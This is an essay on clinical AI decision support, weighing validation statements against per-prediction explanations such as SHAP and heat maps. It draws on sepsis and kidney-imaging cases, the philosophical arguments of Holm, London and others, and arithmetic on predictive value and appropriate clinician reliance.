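# Telling Clinicians and Health Officials That an AI System Has Been Validated, Compared with Explaining Each Prediction

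## What a validation statement and an explanation each tell the user

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians predictions or recommendations about a patient and leaves the decision to them. Much of the newer software uses machine learning, so nobody wrote down the rule that turns a patient's measurements into a risk, and often nobody can fully follow it. A doctor who receives such a prediction has to decide how much weight to give it, as does a health official who receives a forecast of next month's hospital admissions.

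Developers and hospitals can report how the whole system performed in testing, or they can explain why it produced a particular output. Researchers disagree about which leads people to rely on AI appropriately. Some hold that good test results are reason enough to use an output nobody can explain (the Validation View). Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) come close to this view in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, where they argue that accuracy is enough to justify treating today's patient. Others hold that a clinician needs an explanation before acting on an output (the Explanation View).

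Suppose an emergency department doctor suspects that a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She orders a blood culture and a computed risk score, which comes back at, say, 76%. One such tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore from the Chicago company Prenosis, uses up to 22 measurements, such as age, vital signs and blood tests, to estimate the probability that the patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized its sale in April 2024.

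Someone could now tell the doctor that in 6,027 patients at seven US hospitals, the tool's predicted risks differed from the observed rates of sepsis by about four percentage points on average. Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Prenosis, report that figure in *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*. Or someone could tell her that her patient's fast breathing, low blood pressure and high procalcitonin (a blood marker that rises in bacterial infection) pushed the score up. The first statement would be identical for her next patient. The second is about this patient's score, but she cannot learn from it whether scores like this one are usually right.

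### Four measures of performance

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Both depend on the cutoff between high and low risk. With the cutoff set between the ImmunoScore's "medium" and "high" categories, Watson and colleagues found a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.71. The tool therefore flagged 77 of every 100 patients who had sepsis and 29 of every 100 who did not.

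AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cutoff score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The ImmunoScore's AUROC was 0.82.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should have the outcome. A tool can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100. The AUROC stays the same because the ranking does, but anyone following the model would now advise against advanced surgery even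 for women at extremely high risk. Dividing the sepsis score by 100 would likewise turn 76% into 0.76%. Calibration is therefore more relevant than AUROC to a doctor looking at a single percentage, though AUROC is often the headline figure.

### Kinds of validation, from weaker to stronger

Validation means testing a finished system on cases that its developers did not train it on, to measure how well it performs or whether it improves care. In the weakest common form, developers set aside some of their own patients as held-out data and test the system on those. This guards against a model that has memorized quirks of its training cases. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) showed the danger by repeatedly building a model to predict death after injury on small samples and scoring it on the same patients. Its apparent AUROC ranged from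 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 in the full data. But held-out patients still share the same hospitals, machines and record-keeping as the training patients, so statisticians class the method as internal validation.

External validation tests a tool on patients from a different place, period or population, where tools often perform worse. Watson and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which was already in wide use when outside researchers tested it and found an AUROC of only 0.63. Results also vary between hospitals. The ImmunoScore's AUROC ranged from 0.71 at its worst site to 0.84 at its best.

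In a silent trial, the system runs on new patients in real time while the clinicians treating them do not see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data it had an AUROC of 0.90. In the silent trial, on 523 new kidney images, its AUROC was 0.50, and at the chosen cut-off it flagged every kidney as obstructed. The team first suspected the new patients' younger age, but adjusting for age barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and re-saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. Because no clinician had seen the predictions, the failure did not affect any patient's care. Silent trials are still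 fairly rare in print. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for running them.

A silent trial cannot measure how predictions affect the people who read them. That takes a randomized trial, in which chance decides which patients or wards get the AI, and the best of these trials measure what happens to the patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of such studies, includes two on sepsis. In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but this change in what staff did may or may not have saved anyone. The other trial, with 598 emergency patients, measured how many of the first 28 days patients spent alive and out of hospital, and the median rose from 22.5 to 24.1.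 But it paired the warning flag with an automatic message to a pharmacist, so the improvement can't be attributed to the flag alone. Most tools are never tested for their effect on patients. Of 11 studies of sepsis alerts in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three measured clinical outcomes in actual use. Watson and colleagues write that the ImmunoScore's effect on care also still needs a prospective study.

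The ranking is rough. Collins and colleagues warn that many validation studies are too small to give a precise answer, and that testing on whatever outside data are available can mislead. A large, careful internal validation may well be worth more than a poor external one.

### Three things a user may hear

A validation statement is what users learn about all this testing, and it comes in three forms that carry very different amounts of information.

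The first is a bare assurance that "this tool has been validated." Collins and colleagues call such language unhelpful and "arguably misleading". Researchers use the word inconsistently, and a model can be called validated because a study of it had "validation" in the title, even if the model performed badly in that study. Our doctor cannot tell from the assurance alone whether the test was the one with an AUROC of 0.90 or the one with 0.50.

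An endorsement also tells the user that a regulator or journal has reviewed the evidence. Its value depends on what evidence the endorser required. For sepsis software of the same type as the ImmunoScore, the FDA requires test data that represent the intended patients and are separate from the training data. It also requires performance measures such as sensitivity and specificity, broken down by site and demographic group. It does not require a trial showing that patients fare better. A doctor who sees only "FDA-authorized" won't know what the FDA required unless she looks up the order.

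Performance figures are the third form, and the only one that users can check against their own situation. They are still not enough to decide whether to use the tool. Van Calster and colleagues point out that no AUROC value marks when a model becomes useful, because that depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. This is a medical judgment about harms, which measures of accuracy do not include. In their example of ovarian tumors, a surgeon who performs advanced surgery whenever the risk of cancer is 10% or more accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumor.

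### How software produces an explanation

A per-prediction explanation accompanies a single output and is meant to show why the system produced it. The most common kind for tables of clinical data is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed. SHAP, the best-known method, compares the model's output with and without an input's value, over many combinations of the other inputs, and averages the differences. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) explains that adding the scores to the average prediction gives the final one. Suppose the average patient's sepsis risk is 35%. The doctor might see +22 points for procalcitonin, +12 for breathing rate, +10 for blood pressure and −3 for a normal platelet count, giving a predicted risk of 76%. In a case published in *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, SHAP assigned 0.31 of an intensive-care patient's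 predicted mortality of 0.84 to the ratio of two blood proteins.

A heat map does the same job for images. The Toronto team used Grad-CAM, which estimates how strongly the output depends on the features the network detected in each part of the picture, and colors the picture accordingly. It produces a heat map for any output, including a worthless one. Heat maps also mark only places in an image, while the fault in Toronto was in how the files were stored.

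Some systems instead search past records for the patients most similar to the current one, by some numerical measure, and show what happened to them. Röber and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which clinicians found such examples less helpful. The value of the comparison depends on how the system defines "similar", and patients with similar records can have very different outcomes.

Language models can supply written reasoning for their answers. A model generates this reasoning as it generates any other text, one word or part of a word at a time, based on the text so far. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, but reasoning requested afterwards is new text about an answer already given. In both cases, the reasoning is not guaranteed to list the factors that produced the answer.

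A second procedure generates most of these explanations after the system has produced its output. The exception is what Röber and colleagues call a glass-box model, such as a short set of weighted rules, where the user can trace the prediction through the model itself.

An after-the-fact explanation may misdescribe the model. For example, if a high procalcitonin raises the risk only when blood pressure is also low, SHAP splits the joint effect between the two, and the doctor sees two separate bars with no sign that one effect depends on the other. An explanation may also describe the model correctly but mislead the doctor about the patient because the model is wrong. *Association of the systemic immune-inflammation index with consciousness disturbance*, a study of patients with blood clots in the veins of the brain, includes a caveat beneath its SHAP charts that they "do not establish causality,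 biological mechanism, or clinical validity".

### Trust, agreement and appropriate reliance

Whether either kind of information helps depends on what researchers measure. They can ask people how much they trust the system, count how often people's decisions agree with its advice, or check for appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes much the same distinctions, treating trust as an attitude and reliance as behavior, and notes that a person may trust a system highly simply because its output matches their own view. Our doctor already suspected sepsis when she ordered the score. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning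 less closely, so she may barely glance at the list of laboratory values.

People's stated trust in an AI is loosely related to how often they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Stated trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement with the AI, and agreement does not prove good judgment.

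An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A doctor must choose between two courses of action for each of 100 patients, and an AI's advice is right for 80 of them. The hospital then adds something reassuring to the screen, such as an "FDA-authorized" badge or a colorful chart of the values that contributed to each prediction.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, out of 7 | 4 | 6 |
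| Follows the AI when it is right (80 patients) | 70 | 74 |
| Follows the AI when it is wrong (20 patients) | 5 | 16 |
| Agreement with the AI | 75% | 90% |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 85 | 78 |

Trust and agreement rise and under-reliance falls slightly, but seven more patients get the wrong decision. The change would look like a success in a survey or in a log of how often doctors accept the advice. Only someone who knew which advice was wrong could detect the harm.

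The question is whether validation statements or explanations move the last row of that table in the right direction. Hospitals can provide both. The ImmunoScore's report already shows the measurements that weighed most heavily in a patient's score, and the FDA requires a summary of the validation results to accompany the output. A doctor who sees both may be responding to either one, so a researcher needs four groups to separate their effects: one that gets neither, one that gets only the validation statement, one that gets only the explanation, and one that gets both.

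## The arguments over whether validation is enough

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, named two views on when clinicians are justified in using the output of "black boxes", models that nobody can fully follow. Under the Validation View, a clinician is justified if the model has passed the safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. Under the Explanation View, she is justified only if someone has offered her an after-the-fact explanation that lets her understand why the model produced the output.

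Under the Validation View, validation is sufficient to justify using an AI system, while under the Explanation View, explaining each prediction is necessary. The two views conflict in only one of four possible situations, when a system has been validated but its predictions have not been explained.

| Is use of the output justified? | Validation View | Explanation View |
|---|---|---|
| Validated, with an explanation | Yes | No verdict |
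| Validated, without an explanation | Yes | No |
| Not validated, with an explanation | No verdict | No verdict |
| Not validated, without an explanation | No verdict | No |

The view that validation is enough and the view that explanations supply what is missing could both be false. A doctor may need something else, such as evidence about patients like hers. Showing that explanations are unreliable therefore does not prove that validation is enough, and showing that validation is not enough does not prove that explanations are what the doctor needs.

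Both arguments also address the normative question of when it is justified to use an output, but what leads to appropriate reliance is an empirical question. A doctor with excellent grounds for using a tool may still follow it when it is wrong.

### The case against explanations

Much of the argument for validation consists of criticism of explanations. A heat map shows which parts of an image mattered to a prediction, but not what about them mattered. The reader has to infer that, and will probably assume it was whatever she would have looked for herself. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) call this the interpretability gap in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*.

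*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* gives the example of a system that diagnoses melanoma, a skin cancer, and highlights the lower left of the lesion on a heat map. The dermatologist looks there, finds a warning sign, and assumes that the system based its diagnosis on it. But the highlighted patch may also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, which can be correlated with the diagnosis in the training photographs, and the map would look the same whichever the system had used. Heat maps can also highlight the wrong place. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, all seven methods located disease significantly less well than human experts.

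Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead, as a more direct way to achieve what people hope explanations will achieve. In a passage that Holm quotes, they ask for testing across as many diverse populations as possible, with evidence that patients do better and that no system disproportionately affects marginalized groups. Few tools have that evidence, and the argument does not support relying on a tool that has only a good AUROC.

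In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) object to how software generates explanations. Typically, a second, simpler algorithm learns to imitate the black box's outputs, and the user sees that algorithm's reasons. The imitation cannot be perfect, since a perfect one would make the black box redundant. The reasons shown may therefore have little to do with how the black box made its prediction, but the user still feels that she understands it. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that a plausible but inaccurate rationale may mislead people investigating a mistake.

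This description fits some methods better than others. SHAP scores do add up to the actual prediction, but the doctor still cannot work out from them what the risk would have been at a different blood pressure, even though she may well think she can.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for models simple enough to read directly, and they recommend such models for one kind of decision. If predicted kidney damage determines who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they want the rules to be open in advance, even if this makes the predictions somewhat less accurate, because the choice affects fairness between patients. This is a large exception for public-health officials, whose work includes allocating scarce vaccines, tests and staff.

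For most diagnosis and treatment, though, Babic and colleagues suggest treating medical AI as a "credence good", which people use because they trust someone else's judgment of it. Many physicians know little about the trial behind a drug they prescribe, but they know that the FDA approved it and that other experts have scrutinized it and use it. Babic and colleagues think this is enough to justify prescribing it.

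### How far software resembles a drug

The philosopher Alex London developed the comparison with drugs in 2019. Pierce and colleagues quote his central claim, that in medicine people can often intervene effectively before they understand why the intervention works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and its mechanism was still uncertain when London wrote. Doctors' own judgments are often opaque too, since an experienced clinician may be unable to say why she chose one diagnosis over another. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

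London's better evidence concerns explanations that turned out to be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of trials to show that they were wrong. Pierce and colleagues add the case of dopamine, which doctors gave to protect patients' kidneys because it increases urine output, until randomized trials found more kidney injury and more deaths among those who received it. In both cases doctors could have explained their reasoning clearly to any patient, but the patients would have been better off with a doctor who knew the trial results and had no theory.

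This is a good argument for testing, but it supports the Validation View only if the software, like a drug, has been through a randomized trial of its effect on patients, and usually it hasn't. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the US market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Holm's wording of the Validation View covers both "drugs and devices", but a physician who trusts the FDA's decisions on a drug and on a piece of software may be relying on very different amounts of evidence.

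A software trial equivalent to a drug trial would have to include clinicians as well as patients. Unlike a pill, which acts on the body whoever prescribed it, a prediction has no effect until someone reads it. A sepsis risk of 76% may prompt one doctor to start antibiotics and another to wait for the blood culture.

The mechanism of a drug such as aspirin also stays constant over time, while many algorithms change as they take in new information. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) make this point in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, in a passage that Pierce and colleagues quote. Even if an algorithm stays the same, its surroundings can change and affect how well it works. The Toronto kidney model's performance, for example, depended on the file format the hospital used for its scans.

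Véliz and colleagues add that people decide how algorithms work but not how aspirin works. Doctors could not help their ignorance about aspirin, but a developer who chooses an opaque model over a readable one is partly responsible for the opacity. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue against the comparison with the example of radiography machines, which only specialists can operate because the machines can fail in ways that the operator needs to know how to control. They also doubt that ignorance about drugs is a precedent worth following, since medicine should be trying to find out why its treatments work.

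London could accept much of this. The same essay proposes restricting each system to the specific tasks it has been tested for, and comparing it with standard care in prospective trials that measure clinically meaningful outcomes. By that standard, the comparison with drugs is a reasonable argument for some future systems, but it gives little support to a tool whose only evidence is a retrospective AUROC.

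### Reliable processes and justified beliefs

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why test results can justify belief in an output that nobody understands. They call it computational reliabilism, after the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic AI, defines an algorithm as reliable if it consistently generates scientifically valid outputs, even if it makes occasional errors. The evidence for reliability doesn't require seeing inside the algorithm. It consists of "reliability indicators", which include performance metrics and the standards and practices that people followed in designing, using and maintaining the algorithm and its data.

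A reliabilist can also avoid a regress that explanations may face. Pierce and colleagues observe that if a second algorithm makes the first one transparent, the question of opacity then arises for the second.

However, the theory justifies only a belief, for example that this patient probably has sepsis. Deciding to treat her also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do, and on what she wants. Véliz and colleagues object that a justified belief does not guarantee a justified action. Durán and Jongsma had already accepted this, and *Response to our reviewers*, their reply to the published commentaries, lists the common worry that reliability may be necessary but not sufficient for trust. Computational reliabilism therefore does not go as far as Holm's version of the Validation View, which is about using the output in a decision.

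### Whether a simplified explanation is still an explanation

Holm answers the charge of ersatz understanding with an analogy to physics. The ideal gas law explains why the pressure in a sealed container rises with temperature, even though it falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. Holm argues that a simplified model can likewise explain a black box, provided that users can draw correct conclusions about causes from it for their purpose. Holm is responding to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, quoted as saying that such explanations "must be wrong" because they misrepresent how the black box reached its output.

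The reply shows that such explanations are possible, but not that current methods provide them. Physicists know that the gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressure and low temperature because they have checked it against real gases. Holm grants that the real challenge is to build explanations that meet the standard of validated scientific models. So even under this defense, the explanations themselves have to be tested.

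*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) suggests testing for "functional understanding" of a system, which a user has if she can predict how its output would change with different inputs. The paper cites an experiment in which explanations improved this ability. It also argues that critics apply a double standard, because colleagues rely on human experts' explanations even though these often do not match the process behind the experts' judgments either. The comparison seems fair but limited, since a colleague can ask a human expert a follow-up question.

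Holm suggests narrowing the interpretability gap by adding text that names the features behind a heat map. Cinà and colleagues reply that the gap is mostly a problem with images, because an entry in a health record has a meaning of its own, unlike a single pixel. If an explanation highlights a patient's body mass index and glucose level, a clinician may be able to judge whether the output is sensible. By this argument, the sepsis doctor looking at procalcitonin and blood pressure is better able to judge the output than the dermatologist. She would probably notice if the patient's room number had raised the score, but she is less likely to notice if the model has learned something misleading about a medically familiar input.

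### What a patient can ask

Holm's own reason for rejecting the Validation View comes from shared decision-making, the ideal that doctor and patient weigh the options together using the same information. In an example Holm takes from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts, and lists the side effects she can expect. She will want to know why this treatment is more likely to have a good result than the alternatives, but her doctor can tell her only that the system is very accurate.

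Holm concludes that in some cases a clinician may be justified in deferring to a system simply because validation has shown it to be accurate. Validation alone is not enough where the principles of shared decision-making apply. Those principles clearly apply to planned surgery, but they apply less fully when a confused patient arrives with suspected sepsis and treatment cannot wait.

The example shows that a bare recommendation is not enough, but it is less clear that a per-prediction explanation would fill the gap. If the doctor had a chart showing that tumor size and family history contributed most to the recommendation, the patient still would not know why she should lose both breasts and not one. Holm notes, citing earlier work on explanation, that people who ask why usually mean "why this rather than that?" Much of the answer would be comparative results from testing, such as how often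 the cancer returns after each operation in women like her. Pierce and colleagues consider it a proper justification to tell a patient that, in a randomized trial, people with her condition had the best chance of a certain outcome with one treatment rather than another. The history of radical mastectomy also raises doubts about relying on explanations, because its surgeons could have given every patient a full and sincere one.

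The recommendation also contains a judgment about what counts as a good result. Holm imagines a patient called Hannah, who might find a treatment very bad because it would end an activity she values greatly. Neither an accuracy figure nor a feature attribution contains that information, so no output, however accurate, can settle what to do. This is a convincing argument against simply obeying an AI system, but it does little to show that the system must explain itself.

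### Who answers for the decision

Clinicians have to defend their decisions to patients and colleagues. Holm argues that they must therefore understand the evidence they rely on, and that a requirement to explain opaque outputs "seems to support this". *Black-box assisted medical decisions* goes further, arguing that proper care includes being able to explain diagnoses and treatment recommendations, so a physician who acts on an output without understanding the reasons for it falls short of the care she owes the patient.

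One argument for relying on validation is that doctors already answer for decisions based on blood tests whose chemistry they could not describe. They know how often the test is wrong and what tends to cause errors. Pierce and colleagues similarly write that a clinician in a busy intensive care unit will most likely care only about accuracy. But they concede that accuracy justifies using a system across a group of patients and cannot reveal when the system is wrong about one of them.

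That concession matters most when the doctor and the system disagree. Hatherley and colleagues describe what the philosopher Maya Krishnan calls the reconciliation problem, in which a doctor who cannot see the basis for an output has no rational way to resolve a disagreement with it. Suppose the score is 76% and the doctor thinks the patient is merely dehydrated. If she can see the inputs, she may find that one blood pressure reading was a mistake. She needs the list of inputs to do this, but perhaps not the weights that an attribution method assigns to them.

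The argument from responsibility also depends on how much of the decision the clinician makes. Blackman reviews the published arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

### Failures that validation may miss

Cinà and colleagues argue that rigorous clinical validation alone cannot prevent loss of control over AI, and that explainable AI can help. Hospitals can deploy software quickly and to very many patients. The software may become unreliable when its input data change, be biased against some groups, or depend on correlations that have nothing to do with disease. A clinician who sees the reasons for individual predictions might spot such a fault and report it. Developers might spot it earlier and discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. Cinà and colleagues call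 the choice between evaluation and explanation a "false dichotomy", because thorough evaluation should be the default in any case.

A well-known pneumonia model is a good test of this claim. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. Their risk was lower in the data because hospitals typically sent them straight to intensive care. Using the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have endangered them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct, including the weight it gave to asthma. London instead argues that the prediction was accurate for patients receiving standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision that nobody had validated.

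Both lessons seem right. Testing the network on more records from similar hospitals would only have confirmed its accuracy, so the problem would have stayed hidden until someone noticed the asthma pattern. But the people who noticed it were researchers examining a model's general behavior, and according to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for that. The case is weaker evidence that a clinician would catch such a fault from one patient's chart.

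The Toronto failure supports validation over explanations, because the silent trial exposed it and the heat maps did not. How much validation can prevent also depends on whether it continues after deployment. Continuing checks would detect many of the changes that worry Cinà and colleagues, but only after enough outcomes are known, whereas an odd explanation is visible the same day. Cinà and colleagues have also become more cautious in their claims for explainable AI, which they called "our main tool against loss of control" in 2022 and "a useful tool" in the 2025 version.

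### Positions in between

Hatherley and colleagues discuss the "institutional explanations" proposed by Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning. These cover the design decisions behind a system, the reasons to trust the company and its engineers, what they did to avoid bias, and how they worked with the clinicians who will use it. Hatherley and colleagues would combine these with per-prediction explanations and with information about reliability, training data and known weaknesses. An institutional explanation is the same for every patient, like a validation statement, but it gives reasons as well as results. It would help a physician who treats AI as a credence good decide whether the system's developers deserve her trust. A marketing department can also write this kind of material, so it is worth little without test results.

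In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) distinguishes two kinds of trust. Clinicians gain intrinsic trust when they can interpret a system's outputs and the outputs fit their own reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence that the system performs reliably across different populations and in real conditions. In Kelly's account, explanations get clinicians to engage with a tool, and validation should determine whether a hospital deploys it.

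Kelly describes extrinsic trust as a contract with three promises: the system's probabilities should match actual outcomes, its performance should hold up across the relevant groups of patients, and it should show greater uncertainty or defer to a human when a patient differs from those in the training data. The developer supplies evidence for each promise, and the health system verifies it every year and after every update. If calibration differs materially from its level at deployment, the hospital investigates, recalibrates the model, or suspends it. Kelly acknowledges that many of the metrics have no accepted threshold, so hospitals would have to set their own. The contract does not define legal liability.

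This improves on a one-time validation statement, because users would know that someone is still checking and what happens if the system fails. Under the promise about unfamiliar patients, the doctor would get a warning about an individual case without any explanation. That promise may also be the hardest to keep. Cinà and colleagues cite a study, co-written by Cinà, which found that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect unfamiliar cases in tables of medical data.

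Intrinsic trust also has a problem, because a doctor who trusts outputs because they fit her reasoning will trust the system most when it agrees with her, including when they are both wrong. Kelly's division of labor may describe how hospitals come to adopt AI, but hospitals can adopt a system without relying on it appropriately.

A third option is to use models that are interpretable by design. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, compares this option with after-the-fact explanation and reliabilism and finds it the most promising. It is less disputed than the debate suggests, since Babic and colleagues do not direct their main criticism at such models. Cinà and colleagues would use them whenever possible, and cite a stroke model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods. Disagreement remains over images and genetic data, where Babic and colleagues expect that insisting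 on simplicity would reduce accuracy.

### What an experiment could settle

Most of these arguments combine a claim about what clinicians ought to have with a claim about what people will do with it, and only the second claim can be tested by experiment.

| Argument | Normative claim | Claim that an experiment could test |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability gap and ersatz understanding | An inaccurate rationale is no reason to accept an output | Explanations make users overconfident |
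| Drug comparison | Good trial results are reason enough to use a treatment | Patients do better when clinicians use the software |
| Shared decision-making | Patients should get reasons as well as recommendations | Explanations help patients understand their options |
| Clinician's responsibility | Whoever makes a decision must be able to justify it | Seeing an output's basis helps doctors resolve disagreements with it |
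| Loss of control | People should be able to oversee the systems they use | Clinicians notice faults by reading explanations |

Holm begins the article by observing that clinicians hesitate to use accurate AI and that many people expect explanations to make them more willing. But greater willingness does not by itself mean that clinicians are better justified in using the AI or that they rely on it appropriately.

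Hatherley and colleagues cite published experiments in which explanations improved decisions and others in which they made decisions worse. How much these results should matter to the normative dispute depends on why a patient should get reasons. If the purpose is to protect her from bad decisions, evidence that explanations worsen decisions counts against requiring them. If she should get reasons out of respect for her choices about her own body, the woman in Bjerring and Busch's example can ask for them whatever the experiments find.

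## What an average performance figure settles about one patient

Pierce and colleagues concede that a doctor cannot tell from a system's accuracy across a group of patients when the system is wrong about one of them. The average still gives the doctor some information about one patient, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

### The same tool in two clinics

Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A doctor whose patient has tested positive wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct. That share depends on how common the condition is among the patients she tests.

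In a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the condition, the tool flags 90 of those 100. It also flags 90 of the 900 patients without the condition, so a positive result is right 50% of the time. In a clinic where only 10 of every 1,000 patients have it, the tool flags 9 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990, so a positive result is right about 8% of the time. The validation statement is true in both clinics, but a flagged patient is not 90% likely to be ill in either one.

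The calculation is quicker with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Odds of 1 to 9 become even, and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11. At the ImmunoScore's cutoff between "medium" and "high", the multiplier is only about 2.7. A "high" result would be right 59% of the time if 35% of the tested patients have sepsis, and 23% of the time if 10% do.

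A doctor can use her own estimate for a patient as the starting odds instead of the clinic's average. If she has examined the patient and puts the chance of disease at 30%, a positive result from the first tool raises it to 79%. So an average figure is informative about an individual, provided that the doctor did not base her 30% on the same evidence as the tool.

### When the clinician and the AI disagree

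Suppose a clinician has to choose between two answers, such as sepsis or no sepsis. She is right 75% of the time, and an AI is right 85% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether she is right or wrong.

| | Calculation | Patients out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.85 × 0.75 | 6,375 |
| Only the AI right | 0.85 × 0.25 | 2,125 |
| Only the clinician right | 0.15 × 0.75 | 1,125 |
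| Both wrong | 0.15 × 0.25 | 375 |

The AI and the clinician disagree about 3,250 patients, or 32.5%, and the AI is right about 65% of those. If the clinician knows only the two averages, she can't tell the 2,125 patients the AI gets right from the 1,125 she gets right, so her best rule is to always follow the AI, which makes her right 85% of the time. Someone who could always pick the correct answer when the two disagree would be right 96.25% of the time. The validation statement can therefore raise her accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, and the remaining 11.25 points depend on information about individual cases.

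By the usual definition, a clinician who follows this rule over-relies on the AI 1,125 times, even though she makes the best choice available to her each time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that avoids this. Reliance is how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and it counts as over-reliance only if an ideal decision-maker with the same information would follow the AI less often.

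Their framework places people's performance between two reference points. The baseline, 85% here, is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and always following the human. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations and knows how often each is right in similar cases. In this example the benchmark can't exceed 96.25%, and it reaches that only if the cases contain enough information to show whether the AI or the human is right whenever they disagree.

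### What an explanation has to achieve

Suppose the hospital adds an explanation to each output, and clinicians then accept the AI's answer in 90% of the disagreements where the AI is right and 70% of those where it is wrong. Their accuracy is 63.75 + 0.9 × 21.25 + 0.3 × 11.25 = 86.25%, slightly better than always following the AI. If the explanations are equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong, and clinicians accept 90% of its answers in both cases, their accuracy is 84%. They would have done better if they had ignored the explanations and always followed the AI.

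To find the general condition, let *r* be the rate at which clinicians accept the AI's answer in disagreements where it is right, and *w* the rate where it is wrong. Overruling right advice loses 21.25 × (1 − *r*) points compared with always following the AI, and overruling wrong advice gains 11.25 × (1 − *w*). The explanation beats the simple rule only if

(1 − *w*) / (1 − *r*) > 21.25 / 11.25 ≈ 1.9

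To correct more errors than they introduce, clinicians must overrule wrong advice nearly twice as often as right advice, as a share of each. If they accept 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, they overrule 10% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 3. In general, the ratio must exceed the number of cases only the AI gets right divided by the number only the clinician gets right.

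This is the problem of the two clinics again, with the explanation as a test for AI errors. Each overruling is a positive result, and more than half of them have to be correct. (If one kind of mistake does more harm, the cases need to be weighted accordingly.) As with any test, false alarms matter more when what it tests for is rare, so if the AI's accuracy rises to 95%, the required ratio rises from 1.9 to 6.3. With the same acceptance rates, the explanation that helped before now leaves clinicians at 93.75% accuracy, below the 95% they would get by always following the AI.

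An explanation can also look useful without helping clinicians tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Clinicians who accept the AI's answer in 60% of all disagreements, whichever side is right, are correct 81% of the time. An explanation that persuades them to accept 90% raises this to 84%. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 257 medical students in which something similar may have happened. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, and the net effect was positive because the AI was right 73% of the time. In a case like this, a hospital could improve accuracy at least as much by persuading people to follow the AI in general.

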